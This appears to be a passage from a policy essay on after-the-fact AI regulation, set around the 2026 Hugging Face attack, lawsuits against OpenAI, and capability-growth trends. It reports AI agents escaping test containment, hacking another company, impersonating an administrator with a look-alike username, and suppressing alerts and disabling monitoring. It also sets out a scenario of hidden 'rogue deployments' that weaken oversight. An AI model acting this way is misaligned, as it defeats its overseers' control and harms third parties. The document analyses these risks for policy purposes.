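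That is a good argument against the standard, since a regulator cannot use a test that every product fails to decide which products to withdraw. The demonstration is less reassuring, because a technique that reveals minor flaws in simple code might also reveal serious flaws in difficult code, where Fable 5 could be more capable than its rivals. Outsiders cannot determine whether it does without the government's evidence, and Anthropic had a large commercial interest in getting its models back. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

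Anthropic also says that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to harm. The directive therefore did not meet Scherer's definition of after-the-fact regulation, which requires that harm has occurred. It did meet the IEET commentary's definition, because the models were already on sale.

The order shows that a hosted model can be switched off within hours if its developer complies. Anthropic's chief executive had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5, according to a Politico report that Bove cites, so the legal order made a difference. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and relied heavily on federal contracts, which made defiance expensive. A developer in another country might have refused.

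The legal basis was also narrow, as it had been for the FDA's seizure of Elixir Sulfanilamide. The Commerce Department could act against Fable 5 because foreigners were using it, so the same power would have been little help against a dangerous model that only Americans used.

A recall also disrupts customers. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to look for every tool that used either model, including software that automatically switches to the newest version. Few businesses could have depended on Fable 5 three days after its launch. If hospitals and banks had relied on it for a year, the government would have had to choose between withdrawing it more slowly and causing more harm, which is the difficulty Collingridge described.

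### What a recall cannot reach

A developer that cuts off its customers still has the model's weights on its own computers. The directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models, but its terms did not bar American employees. Internal use can also be dangerous. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that no customer could buy, so a ban on sales would not have stopped them.

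Governments cannot recall open-weight models, and companies keep releasing them. Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026, and Amazon released Ergo's on 1 December. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading hosted models by some months. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests.

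If open-weight models stay some months behind hosted ones, a government that withdraws a hosted model with a dangerous ability gains roughly that much time before someone may publish weights with the same ability. The delay can still be valuable because software companies, for example, could use it to find and repair the flaws that such a model would exploit. But a government that intends the withdrawal to be permanent also needs a policy for the open-weight models that follow.

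A hosted model can also become impossible to recall if a thief copies it. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights would fit on an ordinary one-terabyte portable drive. Copying it over a one-gigabit connection would take about two and a quarter hours, roughly half the time between the arrival of the directive and the end of Willison's access. The thief would need expensive chips to run the copy, but could rent them. A court could order the thief to delete the file, but nobody could be sure that no other copy existed.

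What people have already learned or built with a model also survives a recall. If someone used Fable 5 to find a flaw in a company's software on 10 June, that person still knew about the flaw on 13 June, and only the software company could fix it. Rival developers can also use a model's answers to train their own models. A recall does prevent future use, which is most of the benefit when the danger lies in what the model will do next.

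Despite these risks, there is a good case for open weights because they help outsiders study faults. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers repaired open-weight models, and Vetter and colleagues used four such models to study emergent misalignment. Wijk and colleagues could not rerun the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, but any capable laboratory could have done so if its weights had been public.

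Open weights make it easier to understand what went wrong, but they also let other people train a model to ignore its safeguards and prevent anyone from stopping the system. This tradeoff is reasonable for a model whose worst failures are small. It is a bad one for a model that could do irreversible damage, because by the time investigators can explain a failure, nobody may be able to act on the explanation.

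### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His office had announced an investigation in September and formally demanded information from the company at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The 31-page complaint names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants (California Attorney General's Office, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, 2026).

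Bonta argues that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by testing dangerous models without proper oversight and by misleading the public about its precautions. The law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also argues that OpenAI is a public nuisance under state law. A public nuisance is conduct that interferes with rights shared by a whole community, such as the use of a clean river. The state fears that agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals and banks, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

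These laws suit cases in which the danger was much larger than the damage. Since 2004, private plaintiffs suing under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property, but the attorney general has not. California can therefore sue over risky conduct even if the only direct victim recovered quickly. This partly fills a gap in Weil's scheme, under which nobody can sue until an accident has injured someone.

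Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". If these figures are right, OpenAI had disclosed only about a third of the known incidents. The count does not show how serious the others were, and many may have been minor. But it supports the suspicion that harm by AI agents is harder to notice than it looks.

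Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI responded to its demands during its investigation with "self-serving blog posts", other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. A court, unlike Wijk and colleagues, can order the company to hand over its records.

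### What California wants from the court

The state is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. It also wants the company to return improperly obtained money, surrender any profits from the practices, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

The size of the penalties depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company that Florida's lawyers value at more than $850 billion. If the court counted each person OpenAI misled, and there were one million of them, the total would be $5 billion. In the economic models of liability, only the larger sum would give the company much reason to change its behaviour. A court order governing future tests could matter more than either penalty.

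OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that, since the attack, the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions.

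The reply could help OpenAI if its tests were no looser than its rivals', because a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care often looks at what similar companies do. But common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, even though most owners did not supply them. The reply could also hurt OpenAI, because if every laboratory knew that agents could escape from tests, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected this test to fail.

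Other plaintiffs have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same fact and sued several developers together. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profit groups accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of breaking the same California law. Their examples include an attempt to hack a university's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and access to paywalled vote counts in Georgia. If the allegations are accurate, OpenAI is right that the problem is widespread.

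### Harm from a test, not a product

Most earlier cases against AI developers concern products that people were already using. For example, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports a lawsuit by a woman who says the chatbot fuelled a stalker's delusions. She claims that OpenAI was negligent, designed ChatGPT badly and failed to warn people of its dangers. The court can compare the product with a safer design and ask what a warning would have changed.

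These questions fit the July attack poorly. The victim, Hugging Face, had not bought or used the model that broke into its servers, so a warning to customers would not have helped it. A judge also cannot simply call the model defective because OpenAI left safeguards out of the test, since testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. The legal dispute is therefore about how well OpenAI isolated the agents during the test, who was watching them, and what staff did when they saw warning signs.

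*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes OpenAI as having "released" the experimental model, although the attack came from an internal test. The difference between release and internal testing could decide a case, because a rule about products may not apply to something that nobody has sold.

Criminal law poses a different difficulty because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*). OpenAI's staff told the agents to attack software inside the test but did not tell them to attack Hugging Face. A prosecutor would have to prove that some person intended the intrusion, or persuade a court to take the large step of attributing the agents' purpose to the company. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes lawmakers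 and lawyers weighing the federal hacking statute, Federal Trade Commission rules and new legislation, and suggests that existing law may offer no clear answer.

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, is more optimistic and thinks existing cyber laws are probably sufficient, according to *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* (Bolt, 2026). His view deserves some weight, since his company suffered the attack and has no obvious reason to protect OpenAI. But Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models freely, so new restrictions could hurt it a good deal.

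### Other states and the Federal Trade Commission

In August 2026 the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI about the attack, demanding greater transparency (City & State PA, 2026). According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, they also told OpenAI to preserve all relevant records, protect employees who report harmful conduct, and stop the tests that had led to the breach until it could show that it could run them safely. A letter cannot compel a company to do any of this, but the demand to keep records has some force because a company that destroys evidence after receiving such a letter risks serious penalties in a later case.

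Florida had sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the attack and over a different kind of harm. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing its dangers, and that the chatbot has encouraged suicides and helped people plan mass shootings. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* reports ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence and product liability. The suit also seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

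Suing Altman matters for deterrence because shareholders ultimately pay a company's fine, while the person who made the decision may lose little. A judgment against him personally would give executives their own reason to be careful. To win one, Florida must prove that Altman took part in the conduct it complains of, not merely that he ran the company. Its lawyers allege that he personally chose which features of ChatGPT went into production.

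By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT, Boone reports. The Canadian province of British Columbia has also sued over a mass school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to the Straits Times. These cases all involve identifiable victims and a product on the market, so they resemble ordinary litigation more than California's case does.

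The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer protection law, began investigating AI developers in the summer of 2026. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios. The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it did not have to wait for Congress to pass an AI law. But that power works best against broken promises, so it is harder to use against a company that says little about its safety measures.

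| Action in 2026 | Conduct at issue | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department directive, June | Foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Took effect the same day |
| Florida's lawsuit, June | Harm from ChatGPT | Could lead to penalties and court orders, including against Altman |
| Letter from 15 states, August | The tests that led to the Hugging Face attack | Cannot compel OpenAI, but puts it on notice to keep records |
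| FTC investigation, from summer | Possible deception or unfairness by AI developers | Can demand documents and testimony, and may lead to a case |
| California's lawsuit, November | Testing without adequate safeguards, and misleading statements | Could lead to penalties and orders governing future tests |

### Could OpenAI have foreseen the attack?

No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI is liable for the Hugging Face attack. California's case was less than three weeks old in early December. The government actions have so far produced information, such as the count of 80 incidents, but have not set a binding standard of care for testing AI agents.

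Foreseeability is likely to be a central issue. The California Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" but also says that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". The two statements are compatible. The owner of a dog that has bitten several people can predict that it will bite somebody if it gets loose, but not whom or when. California argues that OpenAI knew its models were skilled at hacking and willing to deceive, and so should have expected trouble if the test environment leaked.

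American courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact events, so the result may depend on how broadly a judge describes what happened. On a broad description, agents trained to hack escaped a test and broke into someone else's computers, which OpenAI could hardly call a surprise. A narrower description would add that hundreds of agents organised themselves through a store of software packages and attacked another company for clues about a grader, which probably nobody foresaw. The broader description seems fairer here, because isolating the agents properly would have prevented the attack whatever their plan was.

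The warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June help California's case. OpenAI can answer that nobody with the authority to stop the tests knew about all the signs. That may be true, but a company's duty of care includes making sure important warnings reach someone who can act on them. American courts disagree about whether the separate knowledge of several employees can be combined to prove that a company acted knowingly. That disagreement matters less if the state only has to show that OpenAI should have known.

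OpenAI cannot easily defend itself by saying that it did not understand its own model. A developer that knows it cannot predict what a powerful agent will do has a reason to contain the agent more carefully. A court that accepted this reasoning would make negligence law considerably stricter for tests of opaque models, because not understanding a model would count against its developer.

This reasoning works only for dangers that resemble something the developer has already seen, such as an agent escaping from a test. If an agent caused a type of harm that no researcher had described and no earlier model had shown any sign of, a developer that had contained it as well as anyone knew how could plausibly claim to have taken reasonable care. The victim would then face the gap in liability that Scherer feared. After the first such case, every developer would be on notice, and later victims would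 have a much stronger claim. Requiring foreseeability thus makes the law weakest against the first harm of its kind, which is a serious defect if that harm is irreversible.

California law also limits the evidence the state can use against OpenAI. A plaintiff cannot use repairs made after an event as proof of negligence, since companies might otherwise avoid making them. Lecher (2026), in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, notes that in August OpenAI announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. The state cannot use these changes to prove that OpenAI was negligent in not making them before July. It will have to show from earlier evidence that better precautions were available and worth their cost.

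### Is the danger still a nuisance?

In its public nuisance claim, California wants the court to order an end to a continuing danger, and OpenAI can say that it has already locked away the models behind the attack and rebuilt its safeguards. But Boone reports that Bonta points to OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents inside the company had managed to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites a later company report, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had announced its new safeguards, is further evidence that the danger had not ended.

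Courts have reached different conclusions about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld much of a ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court rejected the use of nuisance law against an opioid manufacturer and threw out a $465 million award. The California precedent helps Bonta, but lead paint had already poisoned many children, whereas the danger from OpenAI's tests is mostly possible future harm. The paint case also took almost two decades from first filing to final settlement.

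If Bonta wins, a judge will have to decide what adequate safeguards are. Barmann quotes him as saying the law is the same for a car or a toy: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". The principle is sound, but carmakers and toymakers can consult detailed standards that engineers have developed over decades. AI developers have no comparable standard for how thoroughly to isolate a thousand agents that are trying to get out. The judge could rely on expert witnesses, but many of them would probably have worked for the companies concerned.

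### The argument about how government should respond

Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026) covers a November discussion at Harvard Law School's Rappaport Forum, where scholars considered what the Hugging Face attack reveals about how government should respond. Academics also dispute whether AI needs special treatment at all. In Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Expert*, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center asks why society should treat AI differently from other products. He wants policymakers to focus more on the incentives and oversight companies face when developing AI than on sorting AI systems into types. But he is concerned about truly autonomous agents and hopes the attack was a wake-up call.

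The law professor Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, thinks the story of an AI that "went rogue" is self-serving hype that steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. California similarly blames OpenAI's decisions rather than a machine with a will of its own. This is the right starting point for a court, which can give orders only to people and companies. But the agents' independence still affects what the company should have done. Unlike a laboratory that stores a dangerous chemical, the company had to consider whether the agents would look for a way out.

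Pascal's emphasis on incentives fits the lawsuits well. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, makes a similar economic point, that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. But the states are asking for more than money. The 15 attorneys general want OpenAI to show that its tests are safe before it resumes them, and an order in California's case could also set conditions for future tests. Either measure would regulate tests before they happen, although it began as a response to an accident. An order against OpenAI would bind only that company, so its rivals could keep testing as before unless the non-profit groups win their case or a legislature extends the rule to other developers.

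## How fast AI advances and how fast rules follow

Any court order against OpenAI will come long after the tests that prompted it, and the company is already training newer models. After-the-fact regulation needs enough time between a warning and a disaster for someone to learn from the warning and act. Nobody can measure that interval in advance, but we can compare how quickly AI improves with how long governments have taken to respond.

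### How long a task AI can finish

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed assigned tasks in its own research without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models.

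This measure is more realistic than most tests because it uses real tasks, but OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give the agents. They may choose tasks they expect agents to complete, which raises the rate, or give better agents harder tasks, which lowers it. The rate also cannot exceed 100%, so it can double only once more.

METR uses a measure with no ceiling, the "time horizon". It gives agents tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the results, roughly of the form

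p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, discusses the figure for Claude Opus 4.5, which was 4 hours 50 minutes. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached 14.5 hours, according to the newsletter *AI 157 burn the boats*.

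A horizon of 14.5 hours does not make a model reliable at tasks of that length. If b were 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 3.6 hours. It would still succeed 10% of the time on tasks of 130 hours, so ten independent attempts at such a task would have a 65% chance of at least one success. The 80% figure matters to an employer, but the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is more relevant to someone worried about hundreds of agents trying to break into a company.

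METR originally found that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew roughly threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that, for models released since 2024, it has doubled about every three and a half months, or grown roughly tenfold a year.

The result depends heavily on the kind of task. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks, although METR had estimated a 14.5-hour horizon for another company's model eight months earlier. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, but only for software work that is easy and cheap to check. Passing an automatic check is also a low standard. METR's *Notes* report that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard test. METR warned in the title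 of its November 2026 update that these abilities are "getting harder to measure".

### The faster fall in pretraining loss

During pretraining, the first round of training, a model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gave the right piece a 25% chance would have a loss of 1.39, and one that always gave it a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

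In November OpenAI published the losses (a measure of prediction error) of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times faster. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability that models give to the correct next piece of text used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

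That is a sharp change, but it covers only a few models from one company over less than a year. gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, part of the steep fall comes from delayed progress arriving together, and the fall should slow again.

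Loss also omits much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss excludes the coding and scientific skills that models later gain from reinforcement learning. Kaplan is chief scientist at Anthropic, a competitor, but he published his own company's loss figures too. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indices show no such break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

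None of these scales has natural units. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not proportional to it. So if loss falls seven times faster, AI is not necessarily becoming dangerous seven times faster.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI does much of the work of improving AI, past rates of progress may be a poor guide to how much time remains. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast over the past year as before, probably mostly because of AI's own contribution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,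 so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much AI is helping researchers. If computing power and better methods each used to contribute half of progress, doubling total progress through methods alone means tripling the rate at which methods improve. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so in a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling that rate without extra experiments takes nine times the labour. Cotra's final estimate is about tenfold, because the easier ideas run out, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. If this help keeps growing as models improve, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

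The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI's help with research caused Anthropic's faster progress. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, still updated), he notes that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when agents were too weak to help much with research. That change is usually attributed to large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic may simply have adopted later. If so, Anthropic's progress should now hold steady at the faster rate rather than keep accelerating, as it should if AI were driving it. Another year of data would probably show which explanation is right, but waiting for it would delay regulation by a year.

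Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration in 2024 on one of its four measures, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools.

### How long governments took

| What happened | From and to | Time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon doubled | Typical of models released since 2024 | About 3.5 months |
| OpenAI's agents doubled their success on two-to-four-hour research tasks | March to October 2026 | 7 months |
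| OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by as much as it used to in a year | At the rate since February 2026 | About 7 weeks |
| The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Fable 5 | Launch on 9 June 2026 to directive on 12 June | 3 days |
| California sued OpenAI | Break-in on 11 July 2026 to filing on 16 November | 128 days |
| The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply | Proposal in April 2021 to August 2025 | 4 years and 3 months |

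If the time horizon doubles every three and a half months, it grows by 2% in three days and by a factor of 2.3 in 128 days. Even at the older rate of seven months, it would grow about 160-fold in the time the European law took. OpenAI released ChatGPT a year and a half after that law was proposed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

The start dates are debatable. Officials may have been worried about Fable 5 before its launch, since the government had helped test its safeguards. OpenAI's staff had seen agents escape their restrictions in May, and counting from then would add about seven weeks to California's response time. The end dates also mark different kinds of action. The June directive led Anthropic to change what it was doing that same evening, while California's filing only began a case that may take years.

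The comparison also assumes that every regulatory response starts from nothing. The Commerce Department acted quickly because it already had the power it used. A law that took four years to write can apply to next year's models without another vote, as long as they still fit its definitions. The table also compares ability with regulation, but regulators need to know how long they have between the first serious warning and an irreversible harm. A model could cause such harm at its current level of ability, or become ten times as capable without causing any.

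Some of the delay occurs before a government knows there is a problem. For example, OpenAI's agents imitated an administrator on the wiki they used in May by replacing a letter of the username with a near-identical Cyrillic one (Moody, 2026), but the public did not learn of this until September. A legislature cannot shorten this part of the delay by working faster unless it has already required companies to report such incidents.

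In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) blames slow American rule-making on industry influence and cumbersome procedure. She adds that the Supreme Court has weakened independent agencies by letting the president dismiss most of their leaders and by telling judges to stop deferring to the agencies' reading of the law. She proposes giving agencies firm deadlines, with default rules that take effect if an agency misses its deadline, as Congress did for hazardous waste. Deadlines would not solve a lack of staff. Kornbluh puts the budget of the government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, against $2.1 billion for the FDA's oversight of drugs.

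### What researchers expected in 2023

The largest survey of AI researchers is now mainly of historical interest. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the same question was asked a year earlier, the answer was 2060.

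The answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the median answer was 2116, which is 69 years later than the median for the other question, even though both describe nearly the same event.

Questions about catastrophe had a similar problem. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Other participants were asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The second question covers only some of the cases in the first, so its probability cannot be higher. The answers show that many researchers took the danger seriously, but they don't establish how large it is.

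Only about 15% of those invited responded, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to do so. Knowing how to build AI also does not make someone good at forecasting. Above all, the participants answered before AI agents could do much research and before anyone had seen more than a thousand of them organise themselves.

### How close two specialists think the danger is

Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and helped invent a standard method of training AI models from human feedback, joined OpenAI's non-profit board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that rapid progress could lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and warned that these figures were his beliefs, not the output of a precise model. By his estimates,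 most of the three-year risk comes after the first year, when a government would have had some time to act.

By November he was more worried. In an interview for Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he described the risk of an AI takeover over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. Wilkins (2026), *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes a higher figure from a lecture that month, "maybe 20 percent" within a year. That figure also counts people harmed as a side effect of misaligned AI, so the rise from 4% to 20% in two months is due partly to this broader definition and partly to a change in his view.

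Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the July attack, made a more specific prediction in August. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. The figure describes her impression of the attack's severity, not a probability. In a passage added two days later, she wrote that within six months agents would probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment", a hidden and lasting operation inside an AI company. She did not predict a takeover by then. METR had judged in early 2026 that agents could start small operations of this kind but could not make them robust, so her forecast is that this limit will probably disappear by about February 2027.

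After that, she thinks, hidden agents could recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its work. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the company's systems. Each step makes the next easier, but the later steps also require people to keep handing over responsibility for months or years without noticing.

Both forecasters have seen evidence that few outsiders have, but they are not a representative sample. People who think the risk is negligible seldom make a career of estimating it, and AI safety specialists read and influence one another's work. The two forecasters still disagree about timing. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, the METR researcher Jurkovic (2026) suggests that superintelligence could arrive around early 2028 if nobody slows development. Redwood Research's post, however, put the chance of even fully automating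 AI research by the end of 2028 at a little below 30%.

### AI as a normal technology

The best argument that there will be time to regulate AI comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish what AI can do in principle from the products companies build with it and from people's use of those products. AI's abilities can improve quickly while the products and their use take decades to develop. Most factories, for example, gained little from electric motors at first, until their owners had rearranged buildings and work around electric power, which took about 40 years.

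Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. Hospitals have to test whether a system works on their own patients, and the results are often disappointing. For example, a widely used tool for predicting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system would similarly have to work well in minor roles before anyone gave it important ones. If it misunderstood its goals, the problem would usually show up early, when the damage was still small. If they are right, society will get the small, informative failures that after-the-fact regulation depends on.

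Some recent evidence fits this view. The rejected software changes show that passing a test can be far from doing useful work. Patel also asked Christiano why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore conclude that governments should concentrate on resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm whatever its source. They favour incident reporting, whistleblower protections, better cyber defences and a variety of AI suppliers. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few approved companies, because a failure at one of them would then affect everyone. Most of these measures must be in place before an accident, but nobody has to predict which accident will happen.

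Hugging Face showed resilience in July when it stopped the intrusion without first knowing whose agents were behind it. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) gives a related reason to focus on ordinary safeguards. He thinks rogue AI is unlikely to be able to seize military power, and that measures against poorly controlled military AI would also reduce the more extreme risks.

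### When the developer is the user

Slow public adoption offers little protection from a model that its own developer uses. OpenAI can use a new model in its research before any customer buys it or any hospital trusts it. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company described how AI was speeding up its research while its chief scientist called for a slowdown. The main model in the July attack had never been on sale, and nobody had gradually entrusted it with running Hugging Face's servers.

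Even inside a company, research has delays. In Cotra's arithmetic, about ten times the labour yields only twice the progress, because experiments still take time and computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also strong against the last steps of her scenario, in which governments and armed forces come to depend on AI, but much weaker against the first step, a hidden operation on the developer's own computers. Slow adoption may therefore give society decades to adapt to AI in hospitals and courts, but there may be only months to prepare for a failure inside an AI company.

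The economist Joshua Gans had argued for waiting for evidence of serious harm and then acting firmly. After reading about the July attack, he concluded in *It’s worse* (Gans, 2026) that the evidence had arrived sooner than he expected and that "we don't have good options for dealing with it". His experience shows that waiting works only if people prepare their response in the meantime.

The next warning may also be harder to interpret. In Patel's *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra says the July incident may be the clearest warning of loss of control that anyone gets, because the agents made almost no effort to hide from people. Later agents might tamper with logs more successfully or stop reasoning in readable English. Investigators would then have to ask another AI what had happened, with no independent way to check its answer. Resilience outside the company would not help much with this, since the first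 signs would be in the developer's own records. METR is testing regular inspections of such records and of companies' training and monitoring, but it can inspect only companies that agree.

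## Laws and proposals that act before release

METR can inspect only companies that agree, but a legislature can make inspection compulsory. By December 2026 California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed laws on the most capable AI models, and the heads of several leading developers were asking for stricter ones. Such rules can apply before a developer trains a model, before its own staff use it, before the public can use it, or after an incident. A rule that applied only from release would not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the July attack.

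### What the laws require at each stage

None of these laws requires a developer to get permission to train a model. The EU's AI Act comes closest. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan how much computing power they will use, so the notice can arrive before training ends, but it doesn't give the Commission the power to veto the training.

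Of the laws and proposals that act before release, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does the most to regulate how developers use models internally. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model, including the risk that the model evades their oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their internal assessments, normally every three months. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. California can penalise a developer for ignoring its framework, but the framework doesn't need state approval.

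New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

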